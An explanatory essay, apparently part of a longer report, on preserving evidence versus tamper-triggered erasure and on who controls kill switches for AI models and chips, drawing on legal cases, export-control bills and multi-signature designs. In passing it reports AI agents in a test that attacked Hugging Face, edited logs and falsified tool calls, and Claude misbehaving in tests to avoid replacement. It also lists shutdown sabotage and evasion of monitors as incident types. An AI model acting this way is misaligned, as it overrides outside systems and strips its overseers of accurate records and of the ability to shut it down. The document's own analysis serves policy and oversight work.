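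Article 73 normally gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official online text, also forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless the provider informs the authorities first. A company whose hospital model has injured a patient therefore can't retrain the model to see whether the fault goes away without first telling the authorities, though it doesn't have to wait for their permission. The ban covers only investigations, so it doesn't seem to apply to a safeguard that erases the model automatically during the incident.

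artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when this article took effect. It probably has little practical effect so far, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them are among those postponed. The Commission's final guidance on the article had still not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the schedule.

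According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), the most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55 instead. Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents but has no matching ban on altering the model. In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), still a bill, would require companies to preserve a model's weights and telemetry after an emergency order.

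### Erasure that the owner set up in advance

An owner whose safeguard has erased evidence might defend it as follows:

1. Destroying evidence means getting rid of it in order to keep it from an investigation.
2. The owner set up the safeguard to protect secrets from thieves, before there was anything to investigate.
3. The safeguard fired automatically, so nobody decided to erase anything at the time.
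4. The owner therefore didn't destroy evidence.

US law supports part of this argument. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose staff had shredded documents about its client, the bankrupt energy company Enron, as an investigation approached. The court observed that companies commonly have policies for destroying documents, partly to keep information from others, including the government. It said that telling staff to follow a valid policy is not wrongful in ordinary circumstances.

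But the first premise is too narrow for civil cases, where a court can order a remedy even if the evidence was lost through carelessness. The third premise is also misleading, because the owner keeps choosing to leave the safeguard on, and that choice is harder to defend once the owner expects a lawsuit.

The history of Rule 37(e) supports this reply. Before December 2015, the rule largely protected parties that lost information through the "routine, good faith operation" of a computer system, as the old wording reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* shows. Consilio's *When the Bough Breaks* (2024) explains that courts now consider whether the party took reasonable steps to preserve the information. According to the committee note, routine operation still counts in a party's favour, but the party may have to intervene when litigation is likely.

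Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, and during an antitrust case over its app store, the company left each employee to decide whether to save them. In 2023 a federal judge, James Donato, found that Google had intended to keep the chats from being used as evidence, and the jury was allowed to assume that the lost ones would have hurt Google's case.

An owner with a duty to preserve evidence can sometimes leave the safeguard on. A company that has just suffered a break-in may need its tamper response even more than before, and could keep it on while copying the logs to another machine. According to the committee note, floods and malicious software can destroy records through no fault of the party, although courts may ask how well the party protected itself against risks it knew about. An owner who knows that tamper sensors sometimes fire by mistake would struggle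 to explain keeping the only copy of the logs inside the device.

The owner's argument therefore works if the safeguard activates before anyone has reason to expect an investigation. Once someone does, the argument works only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to save the records.

### Locked computers and wiped phones

Uber used a remote lock to keep records from investigators. In January 2018 Bloomberg reported that the company had used the system, called Ripley, at least two dozen times in 2015 and 2016, mostly during raids on its foreign offices. When tax investigators with a warrant arrived at its Montreal office in May 2015, managers alerted a team in San Francisco, which remotely logged out every computer in the office. The investigators left without the records they had come for. Uber said it had security procedures to protect company and customer data, and that its policy was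 to cooperate with valid searches.

Ripley erased nothing in Montreal, and investigators could still get the records from Uber's servers with a later warrant. But Uber can't use the argument from automatic erasure, because people chose to lock the computers after the investigators had arrived. Using the same tool to lock a stolen laptop would have been unobjectionable. The case shows that a safeguard can obstruct an investigation without destroying any data.

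The iPhone's passcode limit is a better example of an automatic safeguard. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone. His employer owned the phone and agreed to the search, but nobody knew the passcode. The FBI feared that the phone would erase itself after ten wrong guesses, but didn't know whether that option was on. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would disable the limit.

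The dispute was over whether a court could make a manufacturer remove a safeguard that also protected all its other customers. Apple refused, arguing that the same software could unlock other people's phones. The government withdrew its request in March after an outside party found another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the question. Nobody accused Apple of destroying evidence, but the investigators had lost one possible source of it themselves. At the FBI's request, the employer had reset the password for the phone's online account, which stopped the phone from making a new backup that Apple might have been able to hand over.

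A current prosecution concerns erasure that a person triggered. On 24 January 2025, border agents at Atlanta's airport asked Samuel Tunick, a US citizen returning from abroad, for his phone's passcode. They had no warrant, which US agents often don't need at the border. Prosecutors allege that he gave them a "duress" code that wiped the phone when entered. A grand jury indicted him in November 2025 under 18 U.S.C. § 2232, which forbids destroying property or taking any other action to prevent the government from lawfully seizing or keeping it. The maximum sentence is five years.

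In *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border* (2026), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb calls the case novel and the law seldom used. Tunick told 404 Media, in *‘The Government Hopes To Set a Precedent’*, that the charges are "meant to intimidate people". He has asked the court to exclude the phone evidence, arguing that the agents detained and questioned him unlawfully. A magistrate judge held a hearing on 20 July 2026 but had not ruled by August, according to Welty's *Giving Police a Duress Code Instead of a Passcode to a Phone*. FindLaw reports that written arguments were due to continue into the autumn.

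If the allegation is true, Tunick can't argue that nobody decided to erase the data. He installed the feature in advance, but it did nothing until he gave the agents the code. If the agents had instead guessed passcodes until they reached a limit that wiped the phone, it would be much harder to say that he had acted to stop the search. His case may still depend on whether the search was lawful, regardless of how the erasure worked.

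### The ChatGPT logs and the case for deletion

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to save all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally removed deleted conversations within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation.

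The order covered most consumer accounts but not ChatGPT's business version. OpenAI objected, and a district judge upheld the order in June. In October the parties agreed to end the general duty to keep conversations deleted after 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

The publishers later won access to 20 million anonymised conversations. According to OpenAI, these dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so the order hadn't saved them from deletion. The months of extra storage therefore look less necessary, although the judge couldn't have known this in advance.

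The case for deletion is strong. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, debts and crimes, and they may do so only because they believe they can erase the conversation. If a company keeps the data and promises to guard them, users depend on its security, on any future owner, and on every future government that can demand access. Deleting the data removes that dependence. The order preserved the private conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and no practical way to object.

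The same problem is more dangerous with phones. Police may have a valid warrant to read a journalist's phone in a country where criticising the government is a crime. The phone can't determine whether the law is just, and a method that lets honest investigators in will also work for dishonest ones. Erasing everything may be the only reliable protection for the journalist's sources. It will also destroy some evidence of real crimes, and defenders of erasure should accept that loss.

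The privacy case for erasing records is much weaker for an AI company's own tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't serving customers, so erasing their transcripts would have protected hardly anyone's privacy and would have hidden why they attacked. A hospital has reasons both to delete records and to keep them. Its AI system could soon delete what patients said but keep a record of which model version ran, which tools it used and what the tamper sensors measured.

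### Designs that protect secrets and keep records

The simplest design is to send each log entry, as soon as the system creates it, to a separate machine that doesn't let the sender change old entries. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, some agents edited log files in their own workspaces, but this didn't affect the transcripts that METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by another route. However, a separate log is only as accurate as the entries it receives, and these transcripts included falsified tool calls. The log should therefore record the command that the machine actually runs, not just the one the agent appears to send.

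This design gives an attacker a second target, which may hold years of private conversations. It also requires a constant outgoing connection from a machine meant to keep data from leaving. The owner can reduce both risks by logging less, but an investigator may need the missing details.

Sealing keeps the data but makes them unreadable to almost everyone. It can use public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts data and only a different, private key can decrypt them. The owner stores an encrypted copy of the model's decryption key on the drive in advance and keeps the private key elsewhere. When someone tampers with the machine, it erases its unencrypted copy of the decryption key. A thief then can't read the model's weights, but an investigator with the private key can recover the decryption key and use it to read them.

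Sealed data still exist, so someone who steals the private key ten years later can read every drive it protects. Sealing is also too slow for working memory. Saving 80 gigabytes of an accelerator's memory to a drive at five gigabytes a second takes 16 seconds, but a tamper response may need to act in about a millisecond. The last minute of sensor readings might take up only a few kilobytes, which a device could save much faster.

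OpenAI sealed the models behind the Hugging Face attack by moving them to restricted storage, removing the copies in their original locations and beginning to replace their encryption keys. This made the models harder to steal or misuse, but it also prevented METR's researchers from accessing them. A company that seals a model needs a procedure for letting investigators run it in isolation.

Splitting the private key among several custodians makes it harder to steal. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to do this so that any chosen number of custodians can rebuild the key together and fewer learn nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 7, and the owner draws the line

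y = 7 + 3x.

Three custodians each get one point: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Many different lines pass through a single point, so one custodian can't tell which is right. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point gives no information at all.

Suppose there are five custodians, any three can rebuild the key, and a thief has an independent 5% chance of obtaining each share. The thief then has about a 0.12% chance of obtaining at least three, compared with 5% if one person holds the whole key. If each custodian has an independent 5% chance of losing a share, the chance of losing the key is also about 0.12%. But these risks may not be independent. The bank managers who handed all their key parts to one visiting engineer effectively had a single custodian. Three custodians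 can also misuse the key together, or a government can compel them to, so the owner should choose people in different organisations and perhaps different countries, although this slows recovery in an emergency.

Publishing file fingerprints, the kind a key server uses to check a machine's software, weakens security the least. If a company publishes the fingerprint of a model's weights the day it starts using them, investigators can later check that a backup is the same model. A tamper response can then erase the weights on one server without destroying any evidence about them, as long as an identical copy survives elsewhere.

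Fingerprints can also protect logs. If the fingerprint of each hour's log also covers the previous hour's fingerprint, nobody can remove or change an old entry without altering every later fingerprint. If OpenAI had published such a series for the message board, METR's researchers could have checked whether agents had edited old messages before the company copied the board.

A fingerprint can't restore an erased file, but it does reveal a little about it. If the file is a short message, someone can guess the message and check each guess against the fingerprint. Adding a long random number to the message before computing the fingerprint prevents this. A thief could also use a model's published fingerprint to convince a buyer that the stolen weights are genuine.

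### Keeping old models

Companies often retire a model within a year or two of its release, and a lawsuit or investigation can last longer. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers future models that Anthropic puts to significant internal use.

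Anthropic's stated reasons for its commitment to preserve its models were users' attachment to particular models, research on old models, the models' possible welfare, and tests in which Claude had misbehaved to avoid replacement. These have little to do with evidence, but the commitment also means that investigators could ask to run the exact model behind an old incident.

Anthropic's commitment to preserve models may not cover every model investigators would want. OpenAI says that few of its staff used the research model that led the Hugging Face attack, and that it never intended to release the model. A similar prototype at Anthropic might not count as being in significant internal use. Storage costs too little to be a good reason for leaving such models out. Security is a better reason, because the company has to protect every model it keeps, including those it considered too dangerous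 to release.

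## Who controls the trigger

Anthropic can decide by itself to keep a model or, later, to erase one. When a safeguard is built into a chip or depends on a government order, several parties may have a say, and they often want different things. For example, a company that buys an accelerator wants it to keep working, but the government that allowed its export may want it to stop working if it turns up in the wrong country.

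### Four powers

Control of a safeguard consists of four powers, which different parties can hold:

1. Setting the rule means deciding what will trigger the safeguard and what it will then do.
2. Firing it may be up to a tamper sensor, a person who sends a command, or a licensor who stops renewing the licences that a chip needs.
3. Cancelling it means stopping the response before it finishes or undoing it afterwards.
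4. Changing the rule later usually takes a software update.

Three familiar safeguards divide these powers very differently.

| Safeguard | Sets the rule | Can fire it | Can cancel it | Can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone passcode limit | Apple, if the owner turns the option on | Anyone who enters ten wrong passcodes | Nobody | Apple, through an update; the owner, by turning it off |
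| Renewable chip licence | The regulator | The regulator, by issuing no more licences | The regulator, by issuing a new one | The manufacturer, through new firmware |
| Parity's kill function | Parity | Whoever owns the library | Nobody | Nobody |

Whoever can change the rule can usually acquire the other three powers. Suppose a chip's rule is that only a tamper sensor can make it erase its keys. A manufacturer that can install new firmware can replace that rule with one that erases the keys at a time it chooses. Many chips run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, so manufacturers already hold much of this power. It may be split among several companies. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that several manufacturers make the components of a single accelerator, and that some of these components have their own firmware.

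A thief who can cancel a safeguard's response doesn't need to defeat its sensor. If the response takes only a millisecond, though, the power to cancel it is of little use to anyone.

### The owner

The owner often knows best whether an alarm is real. If a server starts moving at two in the morning, the owner can check whether anyone scheduled the move. The owner also has good reason to choose a sensible threshold, because it loses hardware or data if the safeguard triggers by mistake and secrets if the safeguard fails to trigger when needed.

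The chipmaker Nvidia campaigns against kill switches but accepts optional software that the user controls, such as the remote wipe on a phone. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, distinguishes such software from hardware controls that belong to someone else.

Owner control fails when the safeguard is meant to restrain the owner. A smuggler who has bought 500 banned accelerators would cancel the safeguard before switching them on. A government that has promised to limit its AI training could do the same with its own chips. Even if the owner is honest, an employee might take a bribe or erase a machine to hide a crime.

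An AI system's weights and hardware may have different owners, as when a developer runs its model on accelerators that belong to a data-centre company. A reasonable division of control is to let the developer erase the keys to its weights and let the data-centre company decide whether anything may burn out the chips, so that neither can destroy the other's property.

### The manufacturer

A manufacturer can correct a faulty rule in every device it has sold, while many customers would struggle to maintain a tamper response. It can also list the serial numbers of stolen devices and refuse to renew their licences. But a manufacturer that controls the trigger keeps power over devices it no longer owns, and it may have a commercial reason to misuse that power.

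A dispute over Polish trains shows the risk to customers. In 2022, several Impuls trains made by Newag wouldn't run after SPS, an independent workshop, had serviced them for the regional railway in Lower Silesia. SPS hired three security researchers from a group called Dragon Sector to analyse the trains' software. At a conference in Hamburg in December 2023, the researchers reported finding code that locked a train if it spent several days at certain coordinates, which matched the workshops of Newag's competitors. They said that other code locked a train after someone replaced particular parts, and that an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab released the lock.

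Newag denied putting any such locks in its software and suggested that someone else had interfered with it. The company sued the researchers and SPS, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition, and Polish prosecutors opened an investigation. The lawsuit was still in progress at the end of 2024.

If the researchers are right, whoever wrote the code set the rule in secret, and only people who knew which buttons to press could cancel it. The railway owned the trains and had chosen the workshop, so the servicing was authorised. The software still treated it as tampering because someone other than the owner had decided which workshops were acceptable.

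### Nvidia, China and the fear of a remote switch

Buyers of AI accelerators have to worry about the manufacturer's government as well as the manufacturer. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips as mature. It also mentioned that members of the US Congress wanted location tracking in exported chips.

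Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to China to resume only about two weeks earlier, and Tang reports that Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips there. A buyer who suspects a remote switch may go to another supplier, even if no switch exists.

Days later, Nvidia argued against kill switches in general. Its processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and a built-in switch would give attackers a single point from which to disable them. It would also be a flaw that the user could never remove. Nvidia compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the customer shouldn't be driving.

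Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but allowed the authorities, who would hold copies of the keys, to decrypt them. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access, because the check meant to prevent this used a 16-bit code, which a computer could get past in at most about 65,000 guesses. The flaw mainly helped people evade the surveillance that the chip was designed to allow.

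These are good reasons not to build a secret command that can disable every chip in the world. They are much weaker reasons not to build a sensor that disables one accelerator when someone drills into its case, since nobody can set off that sensor over a network. Nvidia also describes a kill switch as something that works without the user's knowledge and consent, but a buyer could knowingly accept a documented one as a condition of sale. The parking-brake comparison doesn't show that this would be wrong. Car leasing companies sometimes fit devices that stop a car when the driver misses payments, and drivers dislike these devices but know about them when they sign.

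### Finding a chip without disabling it

American lawmakers have so far concentrated on locating exported chips. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips after their sale and to stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. That May, he and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act*, which would help the US government find out if an exported accelerator turns up in China but wouldn't disable the chip, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) explains.

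The Chip Security Act leaves the method fairly open. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, which could be software, hardware or periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a dishonest buyer could move the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

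A chip that reports its own location would be harder to evade. One way to check the report is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and have to go there and back. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, because the answer would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem more distant, but he can't make it seem closer unless he extracts its signing key.

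The chip industry's trade association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

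Nvidia's later actions make the account easier to believe. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which already covered more than 100,000 accelerators, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia said it would also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

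These checks have gaps. Customers install the software themselves, and Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. A smuggler can choose not to install the software. Nvidia might then notice that a chip isn't reporting, but it wouldn't know where the chip was.

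The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. According to the journalist Maggie Eastland, it would require either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventories. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate had put the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. Support had grown after reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is under investigation for alleged chip smuggling and denies wrongdoing. Eastland reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final version. Congress still had to pass the whole package.

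Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Act leaves out.

Suppose American companies export 100,000 accelerators and 500 of them disappear. Under the Chip Security Act, the government might learn that they were missing and punish the seller, but the 500 chips would keep working. If chips had to keep renewing their licences, the government could stop those 500 by refusing to renew them. But the owners of the other 99,500 would depend on the same licensor and would have to trust it not to cut them off during a trade dispute. China's questions to Nvidia suggest that some owners wouldn't trust it.

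### The AI developer

A developer sees what its model is doing and can usually stop it within minutes. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to deactivate the model behind the Hugging Face attack. An outside official would first have had to learn about the attack, understand it and find the right person to call.

A developer loses money when it stops a model, while other people may suffer most of the harm when it doesn't. Stopping the model is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds the cost of a needless stop divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of failing to stop a dangerous model. Suppose a needless stop would cost the developer $10 million in revenue, and leaving a dangerous model running would do $100 million of damage. Counting everyone's losses, the developer should stop the model if the chance of danger is above 9% (10/110). But if the developer expects to pay for only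 $10 million of the damage, it does best for itself by waiting until the chance is 50% (10/20).

Making developers pay for more of the harm would bring the two thresholds closer together, but it wouldn't help if the damage were large enough to bankrupt the company first. A developer also can't stop copies on other people's machines.

### The government

A government can act for people whom neither the developer nor its customers represent, and it can force an unwilling company to act. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law, which was meant for another purpose, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. The withdrawal lasted from 12 June to 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare.

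*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, calls this use of export law awkward and presents the *AI Kill Switch Act* as a clearer alternative. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

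The text from the U.S. House of Representatives applies to companies that sell access to an AI system and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing used to develop the system is worth more than $100 million. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the system from running, to cut off all users or particular accounts, and to shut it down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

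- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

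The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it might suspend a few accounts instead of the whole service. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system down or moving the hospitals and power companies that depend on it to an earlier version.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no date on which an order expires, so a company that loses its appeals has no guaranteed way to get its model back.

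A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking other parts of the law. For the smallest company covered, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, $20 million is more than 14 days' revenue. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a while than to obey.

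Under the bill, a company could not lawfully stop a model by erasing it. As soon as practicable after an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how the system has been operating. It would then confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would check this through an audit or inspection.

Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the problem with Anthropic's models, but the bill's emergency power might not have covered either. The definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, although they had left its controlled environment. The bill also applies to systems that a company makes available to others, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. In Anthropic's case, the concern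 was what the models could do, but the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident.

Officials may also misjudge the costs, but in the opposite direction from companies. In the same model, suppose an official expects to be blamed for all $100 million of damage if he does nothing, but for only $1 million of lost business if he orders a needless shutdown. He does best for himself by ordering a shutdown whenever the chance of danger is above about 1% (1/101). Worse, a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes or to silence a service its critics use. Court review reduces this risk, but a company could lose many of its customers while it waits for a ruling.

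### Several parties jointly

The AI Kill Switch Act gives one official, the Secretary, control of the trigger. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The alternative is to require several parties to agree, so that no single one can misuse the trigger.

The flexHEG proposal does this for the power to change the rule. Petrie and Aarne want each device to accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorised it. They designed the system partly for international agreements, where there may be nobody whom every country trusts to inspect its AI work. Suppose the stakeholders are the manufacturer, an AI developer, a data-centre company, a national regulator and an international inspectorate. An update could work like this:

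1. Each of the five has its own secret signing key, and the device stores the information needed to check their signatures.
2. Someone proposes an update, and the stakeholders examine it.
3. Those who approve sign it.
4. The device counts the valid signatures and installs the update only if there are at least three.

When each stakeholder signs separately, nobody has to put the parts of a key together, as custodians of a split key must. An attacker who watches one stakeholder sign learns nothing that would let him sign for the others.

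The same method can control firing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker has compromised any given key holder and a 10% chance that the holder is unreachable when needed. If three of the five must sign, an attacker can fire the safeguard wrongly only by compromising at least three. With independent failures, the probability is the same as for a thief who needs three of five key shares:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

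The safeguard can't fire when needed if at least three holders are unreachable, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

Both are far better than the 5% and 10% for a single holder. Changing the number of signatures reduces one risk and increases the other.

| Signatures needed | Attacker can fire it | Holders can't fire it when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
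| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The last column is too optimistic if someone wants to prevent the safeguard from firing. A compromised holder can refuse to sign, which has the same effect as being unreachable. If each holder has a 15% chance of failing to sign, the chance that a three-of-five safeguard can't fire rises from 0.86% to about 2.7%.

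### When the holders fail together

These figures are correct only if the holders fail independently, which real holders often won't. If all five keep their keys in the same model of security module, a single software flaw could expose every key. If there is a 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance of wrongful firing rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the flaw, so adding two more holders with the same module would hardly help.

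Holders can also become unreachable at the same time. A power cut could isolate three offices in one city, and a national holiday could close three in one country. If such an event has a 2% chance of happening, the chance that the trigger can't be fired rises from 0.86% to about 2.8%.

A government can also force several holders to act together. If three of the five holders are American companies, one American court order could compel all three to sign, and a Chinese customer would reasonably regard the United States as the only holder. As with key custodians, choosing holders from different countries reduces this risk but slows signing. A tamper response can't wait for signatures, so in a flexHEG device the stakeholders would approve the rule in advance, and the sensors in the enclosure would trigger the response without further approval.

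Choosing the holders is even harder under a treaty. If two rival countries each appoint two of the five holders, the fifth decides every dispute, so both countries will try to influence that holder. If each country insists on a veto instead, neither can impose a rule on the other, but they may never agree to update a rule that has stopped working.

Petrie and Aarne try to make such an arrangement easier to accept by requiring that the system be open source and that third parties be able to check a device for backdoors. This would address part of China's complaint about the H20, since Chinese engineers could examine the design. They would still have to check that the chips they received matched that design.

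### Different numbers for different powers

Different powers can require different numbers of signatures. Stopping a program does little lasting harm, so two signatures might be enough. Permanently disabling 100,000 accelerators might need four, even though this means an 8.1% chance that the holders can't do it when they should.

The rule for cancelling the response needs as much care as the rule for triggering it. Letting any one holder cancel would guard against mistakes, but it would also give an attacker a 23% chance of having a holder who could call off the response. Requiring three signatures prevents a single corrupt holder from protecting a thief, but makes a false alarm slower to stop.

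The power to change the approval rule is the most dangerous one to make easy to use. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change the conditions for accepting later ones. Three of five key holders could then approve an update that removed the other two, leaving themselves in full control. Many national constitutions require a larger majority for an amendment than for an ordinary law, and a device could similarly require four signatures for any update that changes who may sign. It could also wait 30 days before installing such an update, giving its owner time to object or switch the device off.
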